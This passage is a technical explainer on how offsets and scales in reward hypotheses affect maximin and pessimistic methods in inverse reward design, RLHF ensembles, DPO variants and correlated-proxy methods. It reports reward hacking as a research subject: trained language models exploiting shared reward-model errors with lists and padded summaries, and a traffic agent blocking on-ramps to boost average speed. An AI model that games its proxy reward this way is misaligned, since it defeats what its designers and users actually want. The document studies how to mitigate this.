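They attribute the first result to sampling. The robot holds a limited number of weight vectors drawn from the posterior. With separate minimums, at least one sample must penalise each dangerous terrain, but it can be a different sample for each. With a single minimum, one sample must penalise all of them. For example, suppose each of four unfamiliar terrains is equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the rest. With five samples, there is an 88 per cent chance that every terrain has a bad weight in at least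 one sample, but only a 28 per cent chance that at least one sample has bad weights for all four.

They attribute the second result to the similarity between the training and test maps. The test maps contained little lava, so the robot could usually find a route similar to one from training. They expect the best reference return to depend on the situation.

The measure is also narrow, because a robot that never moved would never enter lava. Training counts did better as a reference than the initial state, even though this measure would seem to favour the initial state. The comparison supports using training counts on maps much like the training maps, but it provides little evidence about how much useful work the robot gives up.

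### When the training return is out of reach

The training reference works best when some policy at deployment can match the training return under every hypothesis. That policy's lowest relative return is zero at any scale, and no policy that falls short of the reference under some hypothesis can beat the matching policy. The choice between policies that improve on the reference under every hypothesis can still depend on scale. If two policies have relative returns of (5, 1) and (2, 3) under two hypotheses, maximin picks the second policy. Multiplying the second hypothesis by 10 gives (5, 10) and (2, 30), and maximin picks the first.

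The guarantee no longer holds on a harder deployment map. Suppose the robot earned 8 in training under both hypotheses, but now has only the three policies from the table. The relative returns are −8 and −8 for staying put, −2 and −2 for the long path, and 1 and −18 for the shortcut. The robot still takes the long path, but it switches to the shortcut if the scale of "harmful" falls below 1/9. At a scale of 0.1, the shortcut's worst case is −1.8 and the long path's is still −2. If the training return had been 6, no scale could have made the robot take the shortcut.

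Offsets can also reappear if the training and test episodes have different lengths. A constant of 2 per step adds 20 to a ten-step training run and 24 to a twelve-step test run, so subtracting the training return leaves 4. Subtracting the average per-step training reward from the reward at each test step removes the constant, but if the robot can end the episode early, it also changes how much the robot gains from ending it.

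An alternative is to run the training-time policy in the new environment and use its return there, which the robot can always match. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) does this with an existing baseline policy when the uncertainty is about how the world responds to actions. In its example, the best policy earns 11 in one possible world and −9 in another, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. A rule that compares the best policy's worst return with the baseline's best return rejects the best policy, because −9 is less than 10. Comparing the two policies within each world shows that the best policy earns 1 more in both.

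For Alice's robot, this alternative would be a disaster. The policy that optimizes her proxy drives through lava on the test map, so the lava route would become the reference, and maximin would pick the lava, as it did when the lava route's feature counts were the zero point. The training return is a safer reference because it comes from a map without lava, but for the same reason the robot may be unable to match it. (Brown and colleagues use a demonstrator's return instead.)

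### Later work on reference returns

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the three reference returns, and some later planners use no reference return. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a robot on a 12 × 12 grid asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each new environment. While it is still unsure, the robot plans with either the lowest sampled reward in each cell or the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts two standard deviations from the mean in a grid world with one unfamiliar tile. Using the mean alone, the agent values moving through the tile at 8.0 and moving around it at 5.2. The penalty lowers the first value to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

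Offsets still affect the result when disagreement is penalised in this way. With equally likely hypotheses, the mean minus two standard deviations is 0 for staying put, 6 for the long path and −19.5 for the shortcut. Adding 20 to every return under "harmful" changes these scores to −10, −4 and 8.5, so the robot switches to the shortcut, as it does under maximin.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, deal with offsets differently. Before searching for the worst case, they replace each group of rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping with a single representative. They also set the potential of the start state to zero, which resembles the initial-state reference. This stops shaping from adding a new offset, but each reward function keeps any offset it already had. They prove that the replacement doesn't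 change any policy's worst-case return. It makes the search easier, and in their experiments it led to higher returns in fewer training steps.

The paper's two-action example shows why the start-state condition matters. Each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1, and only the difference between the two affects which is better. If the episode ends after one action, every policy has a worst case of zero. If we keep only the difference and set the second action's reward to zero, the first action's reward ranges from −1 to 1, and maximin always picks the second. If we instead make the two rewards equal and opposite, maximin picks each action with equal probability. The paper presents both as natural choices of representative, but without the condition they lead to different behaviour.

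*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) presents the method most similar to the training reference. The method learns from a fixed set of human comparisons between trajectories and keeps every reward function that explains them nearly as well as the best one. It then maximises the worst-case return relative to the average return of a reference set. Zhan and colleagues recommend using trajectories from the data as that set. The method uses a reference because the comparisons reveal how much better one trajectory is than another, but not how good either is on its own. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with the reference, the method can compete with any policy that the data cover well enough.

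*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* applies a similar idea to language models. Its baseline for each prompt is the average learned reward of the training responses to that prompt. The model therefore compares each new response with others to the same prompt, while Alice's robot may have to compare its route with one from an earlier map.

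## Offsets in reward models trained on human comparisons

Nobody can write a reward function that identifies good answers to every question, so developers of language models usually learn one from people's judgements. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

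Each reward model is a hypothesis about what people want and can be wrong, so some researchers train several and use the lowest score, which is a maximin rule. The offsets for Alice's robot came from how an engineer recorded the features, whereas a reward model has a separate offset for every prompt, and training on human comparisons does not determine these offsets.

### One free constant for each prompt

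Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Given a prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response y₂ to response y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A response that scores 1 point more than the other wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 points more wins 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

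The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every response's score. The same is true of Knox and colleagues' clips, but here each prompt x has its own constant, C(x), because people compare only answers to the same prompt.

Comparisons constrain the scale more than the offset. Doubling every score changes a predicted preference probability of 73 per cent to 88 per cent, which can be checked against the data. But as with the noisy demonstrator, the data constrain the scale only because the model assumes a particular amount of noise. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) mentions that in practice one can divide every score by an extra temperature parameter, and each temperature implies a different scale.

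With a single reward model, C(x) does no harm, because the language model doesn't choose its prompts.

### Taking the lower of two scores

The constants matter once someone compares scores from different reward models. Suppose two reward models score a short and a long answer to the same prompt.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 0 |
| Lower score | **1** | 0 |
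| Model B, plus 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Lower score | 1 | **2** |

Model A predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose the long answer, and model B predicts that 88 per cent will choose the short one. Adding 3 to B's scores changes none of its predictions, but it changes which answer has the higher worst-case score. The switch happens when the added constant passes 1. Above 2, the worst case depends only on A, and below −1, it depends only on B. If the constant differs between prompts, the worst case can therefore follow A on one prompt and B on the next.

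The median has the same weakness. Suppose a third model gives the short answer −1.5 and the long answer −1. Two of the three models score the long answer higher, but the medians are 1 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, so the short answer is chosen. Adding 3 to the third model's scores changes the medians to 1.5 and 2, so the long answer is chosen instead.

Penalising disagreement doesn't help here either. With models A and B, the mean score minus half the variance is higher for the short answer at first, but higher for the long one after 3 is added to B's scores. The shift moves the two scores for the long answer closer together (2 and 3) and those for the short answer further apart (1 and 5). The plain mean again gives the same ranking before and after the shift.

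### The ensembles of 2023

A group of models whose outputs are combined is called an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that minimums and medians are meaningless if the members of an ensemble choose different values of C(x). They solve this by adding a small penalty during training. For each comparison, with r⁺ the score of the preferred response and r⁻ the score of the other, the reward model minimises

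−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η(r⁺ + r⁻)²,

where η is a small positive number. The first term ignores C(x), so the second is free to set it. If a prompt has only one comparison, the best fit makes the two scores equal and opposite. In the example, model A's scores become −0.5 and 0.5, and model B's become 1 and −1, whatever constants they started with. The lower scores are −0.5 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, so the short answer wins.

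In effect, the penalty makes the average of the two training responses the zero point. It doesn't change the scale, so when two responses are centred, the worst-case comparison always follows the model with the bigger gap between them. Multiplying B's scores by 0.4 would make the comparison follow A instead. The penalty also applies only to prompts in the training data, so for a new prompt the network has to extrapolate the zero point along with everything else. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't have this problem, because the ratings fix the zero.

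For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. The 3-billion-parameter models for summarizing Reddit posts had similar accuracy on new comparisons (mean 71.4 per cent, standard deviation 0.8 points). But when two models pretrained with different seeds scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

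Ensembles helped. In the summarization task, the researchers used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the pick with a summary from the original language model. The average single model's pick won 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the mean of five models with the same pretraining and 90 per cent for the mean of five with different pretraining. Taking the minimum did worse overall than the other rules, while the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Offsets probably don't explain the minimum's poor results, because the training penalty had already dealt with them.

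Eisenstein and colleagues' language models still exploited errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. About 8 per cent of the assistant responses in the training data were lists, compared with about half of the language model's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. No choice of constants would have prevented this, because maximin protects against an error only if at least one hypothesis does not share it.

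Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They mention no step to align the models' constants before taking the minimum. Comparisons leave one constant undetermined for each model on each prompt, which comes to 230,000 constants for five models and 46,000 training prompts.

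The members may have had similar constants anyway. They shared a pretrained network, training data and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues report that the variance between members started small when the labels were clean. Different constants would have added to that variance, so the constants were probably close. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the variance started much higher, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from the constants.

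The minimum worked well despite this. In one set of experiments, the language model generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one was kept. With a quarter of the labels flipped, choosing by the plain mean eventually made the responses worse by the gold model's standard, while choosing by the minimum did not. But the final difference was small and within the margin of error. Responses chosen by the minimum beat those chosen by a single reward model 58.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for responses chosen by the mean. In reinforcement learning, the minimum still needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

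### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

More recent work treats these rules as versions of one formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, combine the scores r₁, …, r_K of K reward models into

−β log [(1/K) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β)].

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

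In this formula, adding Cᵢ to model i's scores multiplies its term in the sum by exp(−Cᵢ/β), which is the same as multiplying the model's weight by that factor. With β = 1, adding 3 to model B's scores cuts its weight by a factor of 20. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 10 trillion. The offset therefore acts like a probability, as a hypothesis's scale did earlier when the agent averaged returns, and its effect is stronger when the rule is more cautious (smaller β).

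Hahami and colleagues derive the formula by treating the ensemble members' scores as samples from one distribution, which makes sense only if the scores share a zero point. They recommend the variance version for small ensembles, though they calculate that with five members the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent.

Ensembles also take extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that this is true even when the members are small add-ons to a shared network, and looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Hahami and colleagues list other alternatives, including putting a probability distribution over the weights of the reward model's last layer, fine-tuning the reward model itself to be pessimistic, and sending uncertain cases to a stronger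 language model.

Researchers still use ensembles, but they have not agreed on how to combine the members or how much caution helps. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each trained on a different resample of the data. It argues that keeping a language model close to its starting point in early training can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from new responses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) studies how the members' errors vary together, and does not claim that averaging the members is best.

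### Centring without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It uses the fact that for any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against staying close to the starting model π₀ is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β now sets how costly it is to leave the starting model. Rearranging gives

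r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term, β log Z(x), depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model and DPO never calculates it. The remaining term, called the implicit reward, equals r − β log Z(x), so every DPO model includes a version of the log Z reference from inverse reward design. The implicit reward has no free constant because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. A response that the starting model nearly always gives has an implicit reward close to zero under every hypothesis, which makes it a safe choice for a cautious ensemble even if it is a bad answer.

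PEPO, the ensemble method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, uses a different zero point. It splits the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one DPO-style policy πₗ on each, with a slightly more pessimistic loss. For each policy, it then averages log [πₗ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the responses to the same prompt in the other subsets. Calling this average ζₗ(x), the score of a response is

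β minₗ { log [πₗ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − ζₗ(x) }.

The final policy maximises this score minus the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. It gives each response a probability proportional to minₗ πₗ(y | x) exp(−ζₗ(x)).

Centring removes C(x), but it makes the choice depend on which responses are in the held-out data. In the example with models A and B, if a share s of the held-out responses are short and the rest are long, the short answer's lowest score relative to the held-out average is −(1 − s), from model A. The long answer's is −2s, from model B. The short answer therefore has the higher worst-case score if s is above a third, and the long answer does if s is below a third. The more common a type of response is in the data, the closer its relative score is to zero under every model, so centring pushes the language model towards common responses.

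PEPO's guarantee covers the case where there is a finite list of prompts and responses and the method learns about each one separately. With high probability, the final policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most roughly

√(C* · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N),

where N is the number of comparisons, |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and possible responses, and R is the range of the true reward. C* measures how well the data cover π*. If π* always gives a response that makes up 10 per cent of the data for its prompt, C* is 10. If the response makes up 0.1 per cent, C* is 1,000. The bound for ordinary DPO depends instead on how well the data cover the least-covered policy of all, so it can be useless even when the data cover the good policies well.

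The theorem requires at least 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ) ensemble members, where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| is the number of responses to each, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 1,000 prompts, ten responses to each and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is 51 members, whereas the main experiments used two to four.

In those experiments, a language model compared each method's answers to 805 prompts with the starting model's answers. The table gives the win rates at each method's best point in training. χ²PO is a variant of DPO with a different penalty for deviating from the starting model, and the method in the last row combines DPO with ordinary imitation of responses in the data.

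| | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| χ²PO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO plus imitation | 69.7% | 72.4% |

Plain DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble was large enough.

However, these results don't test the centring. Sampling exactly from PEPO's final policy took about 80 hours on one GPU for the 805 prompts, so the large experiments used a faster version that took just over an hour. This version takes the minimum of the members' probabilities separately for each token (a word or piece of a word) and leaves out ζₗ(x), so each member's zero point comes from the requirement that its probabilities add up to 1. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner that takes a minimum at each step, it is more pessimistic than a version that takes a single minimum over the whole response.

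Centring would also have been hard to apply. The training set has one pair of responses per prompt, so splitting it into separate subsets generally leaves no held-out responses to the same prompt. A new user's prompt has no held-out responses either.

A smaller experiment in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* shows how using the starting model to judge uncertainty can go wrong. There were three possible answers, and the best one made up 93 per cent of the responses in the data. The starting model gave that answer 0.025 per cent of the time and a worse one 99.95 per cent of the time. χ²PO treated the best answer as uncertain because the starting model rarely gave it, and chose a worse answer. PEPO found the best answer with enough data.

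### Pessimism with a reference vector

Instead of training several reward models, Zhu and colleagues plan for the worst reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well, as Zhan and colleagues do. They assume linear rewards, start from the weights ŵ that fit the comparisons best and form the set of all weights w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (w − ŵ) ≤ f².

λ is a small positive number, I is the identity matrix, and f controls the size of the set and shrinks as data accumulate. Σ is the average of (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ over the comparisons, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the two responses. The set is wider in directions where the compared responses differed less.

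The learner then chooses a policy π to maximise

min_w w · [μ(π) − v],

where μ(π) is the policy's average features and v is a fixed reference vector. To find the minimum, write w as ŵ + u. The ŵ part contributes the same amount whatever u is, and the worst u is the one that lowers the score most while staying in the set. If we ignore a separate limit on the size of the weights, the result is

ŵ · [μ(π) − v] − f √( [μ(π) − v]ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ [μ(π) − v] ).

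The second term penalizes uncertainty. The penalty is zero for a policy whose average features equal v, and doubling the distance from v in any direction doubles the penalty. It grows fastest in directions the comparisons did not cover.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the role of v with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). People have compared them with each other, so the data cover the second feature but not the first, which both responses share. Suppose that λ = 0.01, f = 1 and the estimated reward of the first response is 0.5 higher. With v = (0, 0), the penalties are 10.05 and 10.00, so the first response wins by 0.45. With v = (1, 0), the features of the second response, the penalties are about 1 and 0, so the second response wins by about 0.5.

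Subtracting v leaves the policy unchanged if the learner maximises the estimated reward alone, but not if it also subtracts the penalty, so Zhu and colleagues' remark that v does not change the resulting policy holds only in the first case. With v = (0, 0), nearly all of the penalty comes from the shared feature, which hides the uncertainty about which response is better. If v is instead set to one of the responses, the shared feature cancels and the learner chooses the other response only when the evidence for it is strong. A variance penalty based on a distribution over a reward model's last layer can have the same problem, because the variance of a score includes uncertainty about features that all the responses share.

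Their guarantee holds for any v. The learned policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the penalty the best policy would incur, so the guarantee is weak when v is far from the best policy in poorly covered directions. They suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, which pulls the learner towards typical responses, much as PEPO's centring does. They also construct a problem with four actions in which maximising the estimated reward alone has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however much data there is, while the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks towards zero as the data grows.

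The formula doesn't carry over directly to neural networks because their features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can play a similar role. That penalty doesn't depend on the reward, though, so it limits how far a badly chosen offset can move the model but doesn't remove the offset.

### Baseline and calibration policies

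A policy can take the place of v. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) does this in a form that works with language models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains the method starting from J*(r), the highest average reward that any policy can achieve under r after subtracting the penalty for leaving the starting model. A pessimistic learner could look for a reward function that fits the comparisons well but has a low J*(r). But adding C(x) to the reward raises J*(r) by the average of C(x) without affecting the fit, so the learner could keep lowering J*(r) by subtracting larger and larger constants, without learning anything.

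The remedy is to subtract the average reward of a fixed calibration policy, π_cal:

J*(r; π_cal) = J*(r) − E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π_cal.

As with the other references, C(x) now cancels. For a fixed data set, VPO minimises

(misfit to the comparisons) + α J*(r; π_cal),

where α sets the amount of pessimism.

This looks hard to compute, but the DPO formula simplifies it. J*(r) is the average of β log Z(x), and r(x, y) − β log Z(x) equals β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], where π is the best policy for r. The whole calibrated value is therefore

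−β E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)], with y again drawn from π_cal.

Making this low means giving the calibration policy's responses a high probability. The pessimistic version of VPO is thus DPO plus an ordinary imitation term, which pulls the language model towards the calibration policy.

Zhihan Liu and colleagues had proposed a similar method in 2024, with a baseline policy in the same role. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the baseline must be a policy whose responses are well represented in the data, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the responses that people preferred. The language model then learns from the comparisons while also imitating the preferred responses. This is the "DPO plus imitation" method in the table of results, except that the PEPO researchers trained the model to imitate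 the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones.

The choice between these references can change which answer a cautious learner gives. Suppose the data contain one comparison between the short and long answers from earlier, and the person chose the long one. If the reference is the average of both responses, the lowest relative score across models A and B is −0.5 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, so the short answer wins. If the reference is the preferred response alone, the lowest scores are −1 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, so the long answer wins. Neither result depends on C(x). The second reference uses the person's choice twice, to train the reward models and to set the zero point. This is reasonable if people usually choose well, but it makes a mistaken label more harmful.

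When the learner can collect new comparisons during training, VPO reverses the sign of the extra term. It then favours reward functions under which some policy does much better than the calibration policy, which pushes the language model away from the calibration policy's responses. The aim is to try responses that might be good and have people judge them. When rewards are linear, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows at most roughly as √T. This bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the ratio of reward size to β, and another that grows when the calibration policy often gives responses that the starting model rarely gives.

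A fixed calibration policy can hinder this exploration because it determines which differences in reward the learner focuses on most. Chen and colleagues describe a refinement by Li and Yan (2025) that uses the current language model as the calibration policy in each round, so the extra term pushes the model away from its current behavior. In this version, people compare a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model. In a simplified setting without prompts, this method avoids the exponential factor, but the shortfall grows as T to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), which is faster than √T for any β above zero.

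## Fixing the scale with a reference policy

Subtracting a reference return removes a hypothesis's offset but leaves its unit. When the robot could not match its training return of 8, multiplying the returns under "harmful" by 0.1 was enough to send it over the shortcut. Standardization removes the unit as well. It takes a reward function R, subtracts the mean reward m that a reference policy earns per step, and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the reward over that policy's steps:

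[R(s, a) − m] / σ

Replacing R with aR + b changes m to am + b and σ to aσ, so the standardized reward is the same for any positive a.

If we treat the three policies in the original table as one-step choices, and the reference policy stays put half the time and takes the long path the other half, then m and σ are both 3 under either hypothesis. The standardized returns are −1, 1 and 2 if the terrain is harmless and −1, 1 and −4.3 if it is harmful. Maximin picks the long path regardless of the rewards' offset or scale.

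Changing the reference policy can change which route the robot takes. Suppose the reference policy takes the shortcut 60 per cent of the time and the long path otherwise. The lowest standardized return is now −1.22 for the long path and −0.82 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut. If returns are not divided by σ, the lowest relative returns are −1.8 for the long path and −6.4 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the long path. When the reference policy uses only these two routes, standardized maximin picks the one that the reference policy uses more often, whether the loss from crossing harmful terrain is 16 or 16 million, because a larger loss also raises σ. Even if the reference policy takes the shortcut only one time in 100, the shortcut's standardized return cannot fall below about −10, however large the harm.

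### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses standardized rewards to define a reasonable proxy. The paper argues that designers imagine typical behaviour and write a reward that works for it. In its traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true reward is minus the total commute time. Average speed looks like a good proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps with its cars, so highway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps are stuck.

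A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the steps the reference policy takes, is r > 0. From here on, r is this correlation and R is a reward function. The correlation is the average, over those steps, of the product of the two standardized rewards. Adding a constant to either reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change r. In this framework, reward hacking means that a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

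Their main theorem limits how badly this can go. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time, discounted, that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let d₀(s, a) be the same for the reference policy π₀. The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (d − d₀)²/d₀, measures how differently the two policies behave. Let G be the average standardized proxy reward that π earns, and let J(π) be its average true reward. Then

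[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) [G − √(1 − r²) √χ²],

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under π₀. The designer doesn't know σ, so the bound can show that commutes got shorter, but not by how many minutes.

The proof uses the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward. Under π₀, this difference has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from π₀ to π changes its mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²).

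Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the part in square brackets with their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). In the proxy's units, this part is the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under π₀. They prove that the bound can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. This multiplier is 0.63 at r = 0.9 and 0.21 at r = 0.4, so the bound's upper limit is lower for a worse proxy for the same χ², despite the factor 1/r.

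ORPO penalises changes in the states the policy reaches as well as in the actions it takes. This matters in the insulin simulator, where giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The usual RLHF penalty compares only action probabilities, which is equivalent when the model gives a single response.

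In all five test environments, maximising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy, and maximising it with the chi-squared penalty did better. In traffic, the reference policy's true reward was −2,280, compared with −57,380 without the penalty and −1,150 with it. However, the results with the penalty are for the penalty strength that did best on the true reward in each environment.

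### The worst reward in the set

ORPO still optimizes one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng instead use maximin over a set of reward hypotheses. The set contains every reward function R that, under the reference policy, has mean M, standard deviation V and correlation r with the proxy.

The worst case has an exact formula. Write z for the standardized proxy. Every reward in the set has the form

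R = M + rVz + V√(1 − r²) u,

where u has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with z. An opponent who wants to make π look bad can choose only u.

The next step is to write π's return as an average over the reference policy's steps, weighting each step by L = d/d₀, which is how much more often π takes it. This ratio also splits into parts: L = 1 + Gz + (the rest). The rest is the change in behaviour that the proxy does not account for, and its variance is χ² − G². The opponent does the most damage by making u point in exactly the opposite direction, which gives

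R* = M + rVz − V√(1 − r²) (L − 1 − Gz) / √(χ² − G²).

The worst-case return of π is therefore

M + V [rG − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²)].

M is what the reference policy earns under every reward in the set, and V converts standard deviations into units of reward. rG is the gain in proxy reward, discounted because the proxy is only partly right. The last term is a penalty that grows with the change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for, and with √(1 − r²), the fraction of the true reward's standard deviation that the proxy leaves unexplained.

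For example, suppose the reference policy chooses equally among three routes, which the proxy scores 1, 2 and 3. The standardized scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A policy that always takes the third route has G = 1.22 and χ² = 2. With M = 0 and V = 1, its worst-case return is 0.79 if r = 0.9, but −0.16 if r = 0.4. In this small example, only two reward functions have a correlation of 0.4 with the proxy:

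| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | −1.14 | 1.30 | −0.16 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.16 | −1.30 | 1.14 |

The maximin policy takes the third route two-thirds of the time and the second route otherwise, which guarantees 0.33 under both.

ORPO's bound and the max-min formula are positive for exactly the same policies, those with G above √(1 − r²)√χ². If r is right, both methods therefore identify the same policies as sure to beat the reference policy, but they can rank those policies differently. The max-min formula gives the lowest return in the set, while ORPO's bound can be lower.

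### When M and V matter

Liu, Sun and Zheng remark that fixing M and V loses no generality. This is true of their set, because all the rewards in it have the same M and V, and applying the same transformation to every hypothesis doesn't change maximin's ranking.

The remark would be false if the hypotheses had different means or standard deviations. The correlation requirement allows such differences, because correlation doesn't depend on either. In the example with three routes, adding 1.3 to every return under hypothesis A makes the maximin policy take the third route every time. Multiplying A's returns by 10 instead cuts the share of trips on the second route from 33 to 16 per cent, and dividing them by 10 raises it to 45 per cent. Giving every hypothesis the same M and V means choosing to count them equally over the reference policy's behaviour, much like a proposal in philosophy for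 comparing moral theories.

In one of the paper's own tests, M and V vary because the sampled rewards aren't standardized. The researchers sample 1,000 sets of feature weights at each level of correlation and compare the mean and variance of each policy's return. Rewards with a larger V therefore have more influence on the averages. The reference policy's return is M under each reward, so its variance shows only how much M varies. The researchers interpret a high variance in one environment as a sign that the reference policy is fragile, but that variance would be zero if the rewards were standardized.

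### Results in five environments

The experiments use versions of the same five tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues:

- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards speed in place of short commutes.
- **Pandemic:** the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy counts the cost of treatment, and the true reward measures the risk to health.
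- **Tomato:** a robot waters plants on a grid, and the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **RLHF:** a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The table gives standardized returns, with the reference policy at zero. The worst-case figures use the r shown and exclude steps the reference policy never takes.

| | r | True, ORPO | True, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
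|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min, which was trained for the worst case, has a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments. ORPO has the higher true return in three of them. In the RLHF task, averaging five reward models, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, gave a lower true return than either method.

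The max-min policies are still far from the best possible worst case. All five score below zero, whereas the agent could have scored exactly zero by copying the reference policy, since every standardized reward gives that policy a mean of zero.

Estimating L is part of the difficulty. In the larger environments, both methods train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' steps apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's discriminator had barely learned anything. In traffic, its loss stayed around 1.4, which is what guessing would give. Training the discriminator for longer improved ORPO's worst case from −27.5 to −8.8 in the glucose task. With the same change, ORPO reached −1.1 in the tomato task, better than max-min.

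A second version of max-min considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so the worst case comes from a smaller set. Under the worst such reward, it scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, while ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41. When the weighted sums could also include features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy, this version's scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

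The opponent's weights can also help a designer find weak points in a proxy. In traffic, the worst-case reward for every policy put the most weight, or nearly the most, on headway, the distance between cars. In the pandemic task, it concentrated its weight on the feature that rewards lower lockdown levels.

### Steps the reference policy never takes

The mean, standard deviation and correlation all come from the reference policy's steps, so they don't limit the reward for steps that policy never takes. The opponent can make that reward arbitrarily low, so a policy with any chance of taking such a step has a worst case of minus infinity.

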